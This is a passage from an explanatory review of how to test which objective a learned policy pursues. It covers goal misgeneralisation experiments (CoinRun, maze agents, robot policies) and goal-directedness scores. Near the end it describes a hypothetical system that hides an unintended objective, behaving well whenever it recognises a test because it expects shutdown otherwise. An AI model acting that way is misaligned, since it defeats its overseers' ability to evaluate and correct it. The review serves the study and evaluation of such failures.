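| Reward fitted to the true scores, exact planner | 65.7% |
| Reward fitted to the true scores, ordinary reinforcement learning | 9.2% |

An exact planner using the inferred reward succeeded over four times as often as the clone in new houses, but the planner knew each house's full layout, while the clone had to act on what it could see. The advantage disappeared with ordinary reinforcement learning, which had to discover the layout by trial and error. The main obstacle there was finding the goal, since even the reward fitted to the true scores led to a success rate of only 9.2%. The clone also succeeded in only 40.3% of tasks in the training houses, so a failure to generalise only partly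 explains its poor result in new ones.

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a simulated robot arm could reach points outside the region covered by the demonstrations. The method adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it reproduces the expert's actions. In the hardest test, a new policy trained on this reward succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 35% for a clone of the expert. Unlike the clone, however, the new policy had practised in the test region. The policy from BC-IRL's original training, with no further practice, succeeded 48% of the time, so about two-thirds of the advantage over the clone came from retraining in the test region.

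Practice alone was not enough either. New policies trained on a reward from AIRL succeeded only 34% of the time in the same test, slightly less often than the clone. In a simpler navigation task, Szot and colleagues found that AIRL gave high rewards along the demonstrated paths and low rewards everywhere else, so a policy that started away from those paths had little guidance. The better reward increased steadily towards the goal from every direction.

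These results fit the earlier comparison by Villin and colleagues, in which IRL from a single environment transferred worse than cloning. An inferred reward helps when it describes something that stays the same in the new setting and the learner can plan or practise there. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel behaviour research, gives an example of how the first condition can fail. A reward inferred from one city's traffic may reflect that city's congestion or faulty sensors, and will then transfer badly to another city.

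Cloning remains the practical choice when learning by trial and error would be dangerous or too slow. Better training data can improve it, but some kinds of generalisation are hard to get this way. Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, found that standard methods for reducing overfitting taught policies to ignore some superficial visual changes, but were not enough when the new situation required substantially different behaviour.

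### When does a clone pursue the expert's objective?

A good clone can contain a lot of information about the expert's objective. If the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model, the logarithm of a perfect clone's action probabilities can serve as a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this reward compares policies correctly as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. In the corridor with $\alpha = 0.05$, the reward is −0.25 for stepping right from the starting cell and −1.5 for stepping left.

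However, only an observer who analyses the clone or plans with its probabilities can use this information. The clone just maps each input to an action, so it fails when somebody swaps the left and right buttons.

A clone can still behave as though it has an objective over some range of situations. Suppose the demonstrations include coins in many positions, and the clone walks to coins in positions it has never seen. "Reach the coin" then describes its behaviour well across coin positions, even if the clone fails to reach the coin when the buttons change.

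## Testing a policy where the candidate objectives disagree

To find out which objective a clone pursues, a tester can use a kind of experiment that Evan Hubinger proposed in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019). Researchers would train an agent by reinforcement learning in environments where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then test it where those objectives differ. Hubinger especially wanted to find agents that stay competent but pursue a proxy. The test uses only the policy's behaviour, so it works just as well for policies trained on demonstrations.

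### The steps of a discriminating test

A tester can proceed as follows:

1. List the objectives that fit the training data.
2. Build environments in which those objectives call for different actions, changing one thing at a time.
3. Check that the policy is still competent there.
4. Work out how often a policy pursuing one objective would achieve another by accident.
5. Count the policy's choices and calculate an interval for the true rate.
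6. Look for a further objective that would explain the same choices, and test again.

The corridor test from the first section changes both where the player starts (the middle cell) and where the coin is (the left-hand end). If the player moves back and forth, the unfamiliar starting cell may be the reason, so the tester should first start the player in the middle with the coin still on the right. If the player walks straight to the coin, the policy can handle the new start, and the tester can then move the coin.

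Some coin positions are useless for the test. If the player starts at the left-hand end and the coin lies in the middle cell, a policy that always goes right picks up the coin every time. If the coin is at the left-hand end and the player starts in the middle, the same policy never gets the coin. A policy that moves at random, however, reaches the coin before the right-hand end in half the rounds. Counting steps helps identify the random policy, because it needs four steps on average to reach an end and a direct policy needs two.

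*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which it matters to change one thing at a time. An assistant infers Alice's preferences from two past flight bookings. Both times she chose a non-stop night flight when every alternative had a stop. Alice dislikes stops, night flights and high prices, but her bookings also fit someone who dislikes stops and likes expensive night flights. Suppose a tester offers the assistant a cheap day flight and an expensive night flight, both non-stop. If it picks the expensive one, the tester knows something is wrong, but not whether the price or the hour caused the choice. Two non-stop day flights at different prices would test the price alone.

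In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) built a maze test bed called Labyrinth. Testers can precisely set a maze's structure, start and goal, and they know the optimal actions.

### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues ran the best-known discriminating tests, using agents that had learned from reward rather than from demonstrations. In the CoinRun test mentioned in the first section, they placed the coin at random somewhere the agent could reach, and the agents generally ran past it.

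An agent that runs to the end of a level will sometimes hit the coin on the way. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible. Agents trained only on the original levels missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so the coin may have influenced them slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten training runs. Their agents scored nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they collected coins almost entirely by accident.

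When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents ran past it much less often, and randomizing it in more levels reduced this further. In the replication, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level.

A similar change was less effective in a maze game, where a mouse learned to reach cheese in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear in a larger area around the corner during training. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large, even though "go to the corner" no longer fitted the training data perfectly.

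Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked more closely at one of these maze agents, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five area at the top right. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them. Predictions based on three distances in the maze were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after allowing for the number of steps between them. A tester who always put the cheese close to the fork would probably have concluded that the agent pursues cheese. The same agent pursued different objectives in different mazes, which the overall rate of 71% does not show.

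### Telling a different objective from a lack of skill

A low score in a changed environment may only mean that the policy no longer works. Shah and colleagues therefore attribute a different objective to a policy only if it performs well in training and badly in the test, visibly keeps its skills, and performs some other non-trivial task almost perfectly. The policy must also still be capable of the intended task, which they define as being able to learn it quickly with a little further training.

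In their example closest to learning from demonstrations, an agent in a simulated three-dimensional landscape must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from round to round, and it loses points for visiting one out of order. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present. The agent learned to follow this partner and to remember the order after the partner disappeared. Training rewarded only correct visits, but "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the partner" led to the same path.

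In the test, the partner visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and scored far worse than a policy that moves at random, even though its inputs included its recent rewards, which could have revealed the mistake. It had kept its skills, since it crossed the landscape and avoided obstacles as well as before. When Shah and colleagues instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. That is also bad generalisation, but it isn't evidence that the agent was pursuing a different objective. Nobody had designed this environment to produce a misleading result, unlike the CoinRun levels with the moved coin.

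In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could do well by collecting every key it found. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the round trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

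*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows how to check such an interpretation with numbers. It measures how well policies do on levels where the objectives agree, and how much reward they would earn if the proxy were the reward function. A policy that scores well on both measures but poorly on the true reward is competent and pursuing the proxy. For the game with chests, the paper counts the keys the agent carries. The test levels have at most three reachable chests, so an agent with more than three keys is probably giving keys too much priority.

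### Colour, shape and a third explanation

Position played no part in another of the experiments by Langosco and colleagues. An agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, so that it had to choose between the right colour and the right shape. Leaving out the rounds in which the agent had to cross the line to reach the gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The usual approximate 95% interval for a proportion $\hat{p}$ in $n$ independent trials is

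$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}},$$

which gives a range of about 83% to 95% here. Chance alone is therefore a very unlikely explanation for the agent's preference. But the interval only allows for the limited number of trials, and it would be just as narrow if the test itself had a flaw.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found such a flaw. The game shrinks each image before passing it to the agent. In a sample of large mazes, this made the line disappear completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. In many trials, the agent may have gone to the gem because the line was missing from its input.

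They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible at the agent's resolution, unless their colour matched the background. They trained over 1,000 agents in several versions of it. A trained agent took about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for a random one, so competence was easy to check. To measure how often agents reached an object by accident, they paired a yellow line with an invisible object. Agents stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. An agent that pursues only the gem should therefore reach it first in about 80% of rounds, which a tester who ignored accidents might mistake for a moderate preference.

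Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green. Neither "go to yellow things" nor "go to lines" explains both results well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest a third explanation based on how the agent receives colour. Each image has separate red, green and blue channels, and a yellow object appears in both the red and green channels. During training, an agent could find the yellow line through either channel. If it relied on the green channel, a green line would look like its target, but a red line would not.

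This explanation also predicts that agents that prefer green lines to red lines should prefer yellow gems to red lines. In a test with black backgrounds, the two preferences were related as predicted, and one accounted for 56% of the variation in the other. But the explanation is incomplete. Agents trained to find a red line on a black background had only one channel to use, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected them to choose a yellow line over a red gem. The agents split about evenly between the two, and the researchers could not explain why.

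The agents in each group differed only in the random seed of their training run, yet some had different preferences from the rest. More trials with one agent can make the estimate for that agent precise, but they don't show what another agent trained by the same procedure would do.

### Going right or going to the wall

The CoinRun agent could have run past the coin because its objective was to go right, or because its objective was to be at the wall that ended every training level. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by letting the agent pass through the wall. If its objective is to be at the wall, it should stop there or turn back after passing through. If its objective is to go right, it should keep going.

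The agent reached the wall in 114 trials and kept going in all of them. When every trial has the same result, the formula above gives an interval of zero width, which is too narrow. A common rule of thumb instead puts the true rate of exceptions below $3/n$ with 95% confidence, or about 2.6% here. The result is strong evidence against "go to the wall" as a description of the agent's actions.

The agent's network also produced a second output, however, which suggested that the wall was the objective. The training method, PPO, uses one output to choose actions and another to estimate how much reward is still to come. This value estimate helps the algorithm judge which actions to reinforce. Across 950 images, the estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the agent passed through the wall, the estimate was highest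 just before the agent reached it.

A tester who had looked only at the value estimate would therefore have predicted that the agent stops at the wall. The actions determine the behavioural objective, and they fit "go right" best. The value estimate could still matter if training resumed, because it would again influence which actions the algorithm reinforces. The reward was for the coin, so the reward, the value estimate and the actions correspond to three different objectives.

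### Robots trained on demonstrations

Recent robot studies have used the same kind of test on policies trained by imitation. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They start from a network that already connects images with text, then learn from demonstrations. If the requested object is always in the same place in the demonstrations, the policy can succeed either by finding the object or by going to that place.

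In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six such policies on five simulated tasks. They recorded where the gripper first closed, so a clumsy grasp still counted as a choice. In the first test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. Five policies closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 trials and never on the object itself. The sixth, $\pi_{0.5}$, also usually went to the old position but closed on the requested object in 42 of 200 trials. In 14 of those 42, the object was where the target had been in another task's demonstrations, so the arm might have been repeating a movement learned from them. A stricter count excludes these 14 trials, leaving 28.

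This result has two possible explanations. The policy might recognise the scene and go to the place where that scene's task always happened, or it might associate the instruction with a place and go there. Zhang and colleagues distinguished between these by keeping the scene the same and asking for a different object in it, which was away from its own usual place. The table shows where the gripper first closed.

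| Policy | Trials | Place of the scene's usual task | Usual place of the requested object | The requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| $\pi_0$ | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three policies mostly ignored the new instruction. The other three responded to it but went to where the requested object had been in the demonstrations. OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_0$ had behaved almost identically in the first test, and only the second showed that they were using different cues.

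As with the CoinRun agent, one part of $\pi_{0.5}$ suggested a different objective from the policy's actions. The network's attention from the object's name to the image followed the object to its new position, but the arm usually went to the old one. The instruction can influence the arm through the network's processing of the image or through a direct connection. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn to test whether the information about the new position affected the arm. Blocking the image route reduced reaches to the moved object from 29 to 0 out of 200 (by the strict count, in a separate set of trials). Blocking the direct connection increased them to 64. In the original scenes, the policy reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct connection blocked. Both routes direct the arm to the same place in those scenes, so success there doesn't reveal the conflict.

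Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the first route and suppressed the direct one, without further training. The success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ rose from 16.6% to 40.8% on a larger set of tasks with moved objects, so a lack of skill at the new positions did not cause at least some of its failures.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, had also kept scenes fixed and changed the instructions. They measured how often each policy touched the requested object and how often it touched the object from the scene's training task. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the averages were 30.8% and 65.6%. When they removed the training-task object from one group of scenes, the rate of contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4% across three policies, so the policies had often been able to reach it but had gone to the familiar object instead. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT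 still completed 69.1% of its training tasks, compared with 97.1% with them.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the scene overrides the instruction, whereas the table above suggests that $\pi_{0.5}$ mostly goes to the place it associates with the instruction. The choice of instructions may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues used instructions from the training tasks, each associated with a usual place. Many of Fang and colleagues' instructions were rare or absent in the training data for these scenes, so the policy may have had no place to associate with them. Fang and colleagues also did not separately categorize reaches towards the requested object's old place.

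Policies can also respond to conflicting cues by doing nothing. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes tests that pair object colours and positions in new ways. In the training data, the word "red" was paired with downward movement. When the red object was at the top, a policy could move down in response to "red", or grasp the object in the more prominent position regardless of the instruction. The paper suggests that the conflicting cues may also cancel out and stall the robot. A tester should count stalls separately, since they are not a choice of either objective.

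*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a test with a real robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally otherwise. In the demonstrations, each movement occurred more often with one background colour. When the background was white, which usually went with horizontal pulling, the policy succeeded only 44% of the time. It often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, which then fell. After the demonstrations were rebalanced to weaken this link, the success rate was 84%, which supports the paper's explanation that the background had caused the failures.

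### How many trials are enough?

A few trials can be misleading when a policy chooses its actions at random, even if the test is well designed. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied VPT, a Minecraft agent trained on 70,000 hours of video of people playing and then improved through reward. They gave it an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. Mining the ore earned 20 times as much reward, but the agent normally begins a game by chopping a tree. It chose the tree in the first trial and the ore in the second.

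In another test, the agent began with enough logs to make a crafting table. On the first attempt, it picked up the logs in its inventory, dropped them and went to look for trees. An observer might have concluded that the agent wants to chop trees and doesn't care about having wood. The researchers needed more than 500 further trials to see the same behaviour again, and in most of those trials the agent used the logs sensibly. If a behaviour occurs once in 500 trials, a test with 20 trials will miss it about 96% of the time. A tester would need about 1,500 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it.

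Jucys and colleagues made a villager in brown clothes stand still under some leaves, and the agent punched the villager to death in roughly 30% of trials. They describe this as goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent mistakes the villager for a tree trunk. Another possible description is that the agent still has the objective of chopping trees but is bad at recognising them. Both descriptions predict an attack here, so this test cannot distinguish between them.

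### What a discriminating test leaves open

A discriminating test can provide strong evidence against an objective on the list, but it can't confirm that the remaining one is correct. Suppose the corridor policy walks left to the coin in 100 out of 100 trials. That rules out "go right" as a description of its behaviour there. "Reach the coin" still fits, but so do "go to the yellow object" and "go to the end of the corridor where there is an object". A tester can check the first alternative by putting a yellow button in the corridor and the second by moving the coin away from the end, but there will always be more alternatives than tests.

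The result also applies only to the kinds of situation in the test. Shah and colleagues define a policy's goals relative to a setting, so the same policy can have one goal in training and another elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows formally that this can happen when training is ambiguous between two goals, but not how often it does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well an agent's actions in unseen environments can be predicted from its behaviour alone, even assuming that an internal world model guides those actions.

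Testers may also fail to think of the feature that matters. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. The objectives "book a restaurant" and "arrange the meeting Alice would prefer" fitted its training data equally well. A tester then could have varied the city, guests and cuisine without separating the two objectives, and few people would have thought to include a pandemic.

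In another of their hypothetical examples, which is harder to test for, a capable system has an unintended objective but behaves as its designers want because it expects them to shut it down otherwise. Whenever the system recognises that it is being tested, its own objective and the intended one lead to the same actions, so the test cannot distinguish them, however much it differs from training.

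## Scoring a policy against candidate objectives

A discriminating test works well when there are only a few candidate objectives. But a policy on a grid with 400 squares might be heading for any square, and building a separate test for every pair would be impractical. A tester can instead run inverse reinforcement learning on the trained policy, treating it as the expert. The tester records what the policy does in new environments and calculates how well each candidate objective predicts those actions. A trained policy is a more convenient expert than a person because the tester can run it thousands of times in any environment and often read off its exact action probabilities.

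### A reward that fits every policy

Scoring a policy against candidate objectives is difficult because some reward always fits perfectly. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's useless explanations uses a reward of one for taking the action the policy takes and zero for any other action. Every deterministic policy maximises its own version of this reward, including one that walks into a wall forever.

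A perfect fit between a reward and a policy's behavior is therefore not evidence that the policy pursues anything. A useful score requires restricting which rewards count as objectives and comparing their predictions with those of an explanation that involves no objective.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) bases such a comparison on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to describe a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps to predict it. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple. For a network that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

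In the formal version, an agent is a goal plus some rate of error, and a device is a fixed rule that maps what is in front of the system to an action. Let $\tau$ be the recorded behaviour. Each explanation is a weighted average over many possibilities:

$$M_g(\tau) = \sum_{u} w_u\, \pi_u(\tau), \qquad M_d(\tau) = \sum_{d} w_d\, d(\tau).$$

Here $\pi_u(\tau)$ is the probability of the recorded actions for an agent with goal $u$, $d(\tau)$ is their probability under rule $d$, and the weights are prior probabilities. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

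$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{M_g(\tau)}{M_g(\tau) + M_d(\tau)}.$$

The share of $M_g(\tau)$ that comes from goal $u$ is the probability of that goal, assuming the system is an agent.

The corridor expert's four steps to the right fit two candidate goals, the coin and the right-hand cell. If an agent takes the best action except for an unknown error rate, with all rates equally likely, four correct steps have probability $\int_0^1 (1-\epsilon)^4\, d\epsilon = 1/5$ under either goal. The alternative is a device that reacts only to whether the next cell is empty or holds the coin, with an unknown probability of going right in each case, again with all values equally likely. It faces an empty cell three times and the coin once, so the four steps have probability $1/4 \times 1/2 = 1/8$. If an agent and a device were equally likely beforehand, the probability of an agent is now $0.2/(0.2+0.125)$,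 or about 62%. The agent is slightly favored because it has one unknown number instead of two. The two goals remain equally likely because they give the steps the same probability.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on paths through a small maze with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. Their devices reacted to the type of cell ahead and the last move. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability, so lower numbers mean better predictions. If the scores of two explanations differ by 7, the path is about 1,100 times as probable under the one with the lower score.

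| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The results depend on which candidates are on each list. "Stay near a wall" was not one of the four goals, so the agent explanation was unlikely to fit the wall-follower well. In another path, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The explanation based on an agent with a fixed goal fit this path worse than the device explanation did (92.1 against 64.5, where lower is better), but one that let the agent occasionally change its goal fit much better (30.3).

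The devices also have to be simple. If they included every possible computer program, one of them would be a planner that heads for the balloon, and the device explanation could be worse than the agent explanation by at most the penalty for describing that planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs for running time as well as length.

### Telling misgeneralisation from incompetence

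Langosco and colleagues used this comparison to define goal misgeneralisation. A policy misgeneralises in this sense if it earns little reward in the test environment while the agent explanation predicts its behaviour better, on average, than the device explanation. They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, where every accessible square was a possible goal:

| Simulated policy | Agent | Device | Probability of an agent |
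|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders after its starting point has moved | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the policy that goes to the old place, the difference of 15.9 makes its path about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. It can still navigate, so its low reward must come from heading for the wrong square. For the wandering policy, the device explanation is better by about 3, so its low reward is no evidence that it has a different goal. But the device explanation's fixed rules predict this policy only about as well as random guessing, which gives a negative log-probability of 69.3 for fifty choices among four actions.

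Both the policy that always finds the goal and the one that goes to the goal's old location count as agents with near certainty. A tester needs the reward, or the probabilities of the individual goal squares, to tell them apart.

This check shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly. Langosco and colleagues generated the paths by hand instead of training policies, and the three successful navigators took shortest routes, as the agent model assumes. They acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is usually hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

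### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the list of devices with a simpler baseline, random guessing. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better an observer can predict a policy by assuming that it noisily pursues a given utility function $U$. In a Markov decision process with $|A|$ actions it is

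$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\left(\log \pi_{\beta}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

The model $\pi_\beta$ is the maximum causal entropy policy for $U$ with competence level $\beta = 1/\alpha$. Using the best-fitting $\beta$ gives credit to both clumsy and skilled policies. It also makes the scale of $U$ irrelevant, because doubling $U$ halves the best-fitting $\beta$.

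In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse has cheese on its left or right with equal chance and moves towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best model also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, which requires $\beta = \ln 2$. Its average log-probability is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

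The same calculation works for a one-move version of the corridor, in which the player starts in the middle and a coin lies at one end:

| Policy and situation | Score for "get the coin" | Score for "reach the right-hand end" |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards the coin, coin at either end | 0.69 | 0 |
| Towards the coin 80% of the time, coin at either end | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always right, coin at either end | 0 | 0.69 |
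| Always right, coin always on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |

As the last row shows, MEG needs discriminating environments as much as a simple count of choices does.

A policy that always avoids the coin also scores 0.69 for "get the coin", because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that a tester who objects to this can make the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance.

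### Computing the score

For a single utility function, the tester starts with a guess for $\beta$ and repeats three steps:

1. Work backwards from the end of the task to find the model policy $\pi_\beta$.
2. Compare the expected utility of the real policy with that of the model.
3. Raise $\beta$ if the real policy earns more, and lower it if the model does.

The difference in step 2 is the gradient of the score. The score has only one peak in $\beta$, so the procedure finds the best value of $\beta$. In the mouse example, the real policy earns an average of 0.6. The model's average starts at 0, when $\beta = 0$, and reaches 0.6 at $\beta = \ln 2$, where the updates stop.

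When the utility function is unknown, the tester defines a class of candidates, such as neural networks that assign a number to each state. The score for the class is the highest score of any function in it. To find that score, the tester adjusts the network's parameters along with $\beta$, which is close to maximum entropy IRL with the trained policy as the expert. The search can get stuck on a lower-scoring function, and the result is then only a lower bound on the class's score.

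The candidate utilities must not depend freely on the policy's actions. Otherwise, one of them would reward doing exactly what the policy does, and every deterministic policy would get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the tester choose which variables the utility may depend on. If it may depend only on whether the player gets the coin, then apart from scale there are only three candidates. One rewards getting the coin, one rewards avoiding it, and one values both outcomes equally. A policy that always goes right scores 0 on all three when the coin is equally likely to be at either end.

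Leaving actions out of the utility function is not always enough. In the one-move corridor, the player's action can be inferred from its final position, so a utility over positions can give a perfect score to any policy that always moves in the same direction. That utility may describe the policy correctly, but a tester has to decide beforehand whether "be at the right-hand end" is a serious candidate. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would be similarly uninformative, because the model's actions can be inferred from the text.

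### What the experiments found

MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent has to cross from the top left to the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. In one experiment, they made an optimal policy act at random more and more often. With 10% random actions, the policy scored 2.4 for the environment's own reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. At 50% the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and at 90% both were below 0.1.

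The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 probably comes from the noise model. Random actions are as likely to lead over the cliff as anywhere else, but the noise model assigns low probability to costly mistakes. A utility function with a smaller penalty for the cliff would therefore better predict a policy that sometimes acts randomly, even though the designers built that policy from the reward with the larger penalty.

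In the other experiment, the goal region grew from one square to four, and the policies were optimal each time. The true reward's score fell from 37.8 to between 17 and 21, because more policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing it. The best utility found still scored between 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicted its behaviour better than the reward it had optimised. With a single goal square, the best utility found scored 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8, so if the network could represent the true reward, the search missed a better function.

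MacDermott and colleagues also prove that when actions affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, a policy scores at least as high on goal-directedness towards the intermediate state as towards the outcome. A high score for collecting keys therefore doesn't show whether the policy pursues keys as its final goal or as a means to something else.

A change in inputs can also change the score. For example, two policies that differ only in their first move may then visit different places and get very different scores. *Discovering Agents* proposes checking whether a system adapts when its actions would have different effects. A rock might happen to be the right size to reduce the flow through a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if somebody fitted a wider pipe. In the corridor, an experimenter could swap what the left and right buttons do and see whether the policy learns to press the other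 one.

### Training a classifier

Both scores require a planning calculation for each candidate, which is impractical for large systems. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose training a classifier instead. They generate one set of policies at random and another by drawing random reward functions and finding a near-optimal policy for each. A classifier then learns to tell the two sets apart. If the sets are the same size and the classifier gives a policy a probability $p$ of coming from the second, the score is

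$$G(\pi) = \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which estimates how many times more likely the policy is to come from optimising a random reward than from chance. A probability of 0.9 gives a score of 9.

Xu and Rivera also draw sparse rewards, which are zero or nearly zero almost everywhere, so that contrived rewards can't explain every policy. A reward for copying a policy's every move needs a nonzero entry for every state, so it's unlikely to be sparse. In small random environments with ten states, the most useful clue to whether a policy had optimised a reward was how often it chose actions that left it in the same state. Policies that had optimised a reward did this less often.

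This method takes far fewer resources than the others, but the classifier doesn't identify an objective. In a further test on a language model, the classifier learned to distinguish versions trained on one randomly chosen word fragment per text from versions trained on all the fragments. These versions differ in how they were trained, and the connection between that difference and pursuing a goal is still a hypothesis.

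### Looking inside the network

A tester can also look for the objective in the network's internal calculations. Mini and colleagues did this for the maze agent that went to the cheese in some mazes and to the top right corner in others. A layer about halfway through its 3.5-million-parameter network represents the maze as 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. By looking at these grids, they found 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was.

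A channel can track the cheese without affecting what the agent does, so they replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, although they also carry some other information.

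The researchers could often send the agent past the real cheese to a chosen part of the maze by changing one number out of 32,768. They set the value at the matching position in one channel to +5.5. This worked less well for targets far from the usual route to the top right corner. Changing all 11 channels helped slightly, and moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

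These experiments show which internal quantity caused a choice, which no score based on behaviour can do. But they didn't find a single place where the network stores its objective. The researchers calculated how the activations differ with and without cheese, and subtracting that difference made the agent less likely to go for the cheese. Adding it had no effect. If the difference measured how strongly the agent pursues cheese, adding it should have made the agent more likely to go for it. Subtracting the difference seems instead to remove information about the cheese that the rest of the network uses.

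An agent's activations can also help to distinguish a wrong objective from a wrong belief. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded a rough map of a grid from a language-model agent's activations, including the positions of the agent and the goal. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. An agent that walks to the wrong square because its map is wrong may still have the intended objective, but comparing its moves with the real grid would not reveal this.

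### Do these scores measure a property of the policy?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and that a different but equally reasonable model would produce a different score.

Part of their argument is that a goal can be described more or less specifically. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also give examples where the formal answer seems wrong. If there is no cheese in the maze, every policy scores 0 for obtaining cheese, even a careful search of every corner. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which a model of one agent in a passive environment leaves out. Including the second mouse's reasoning quickly makes the calculation intractable.

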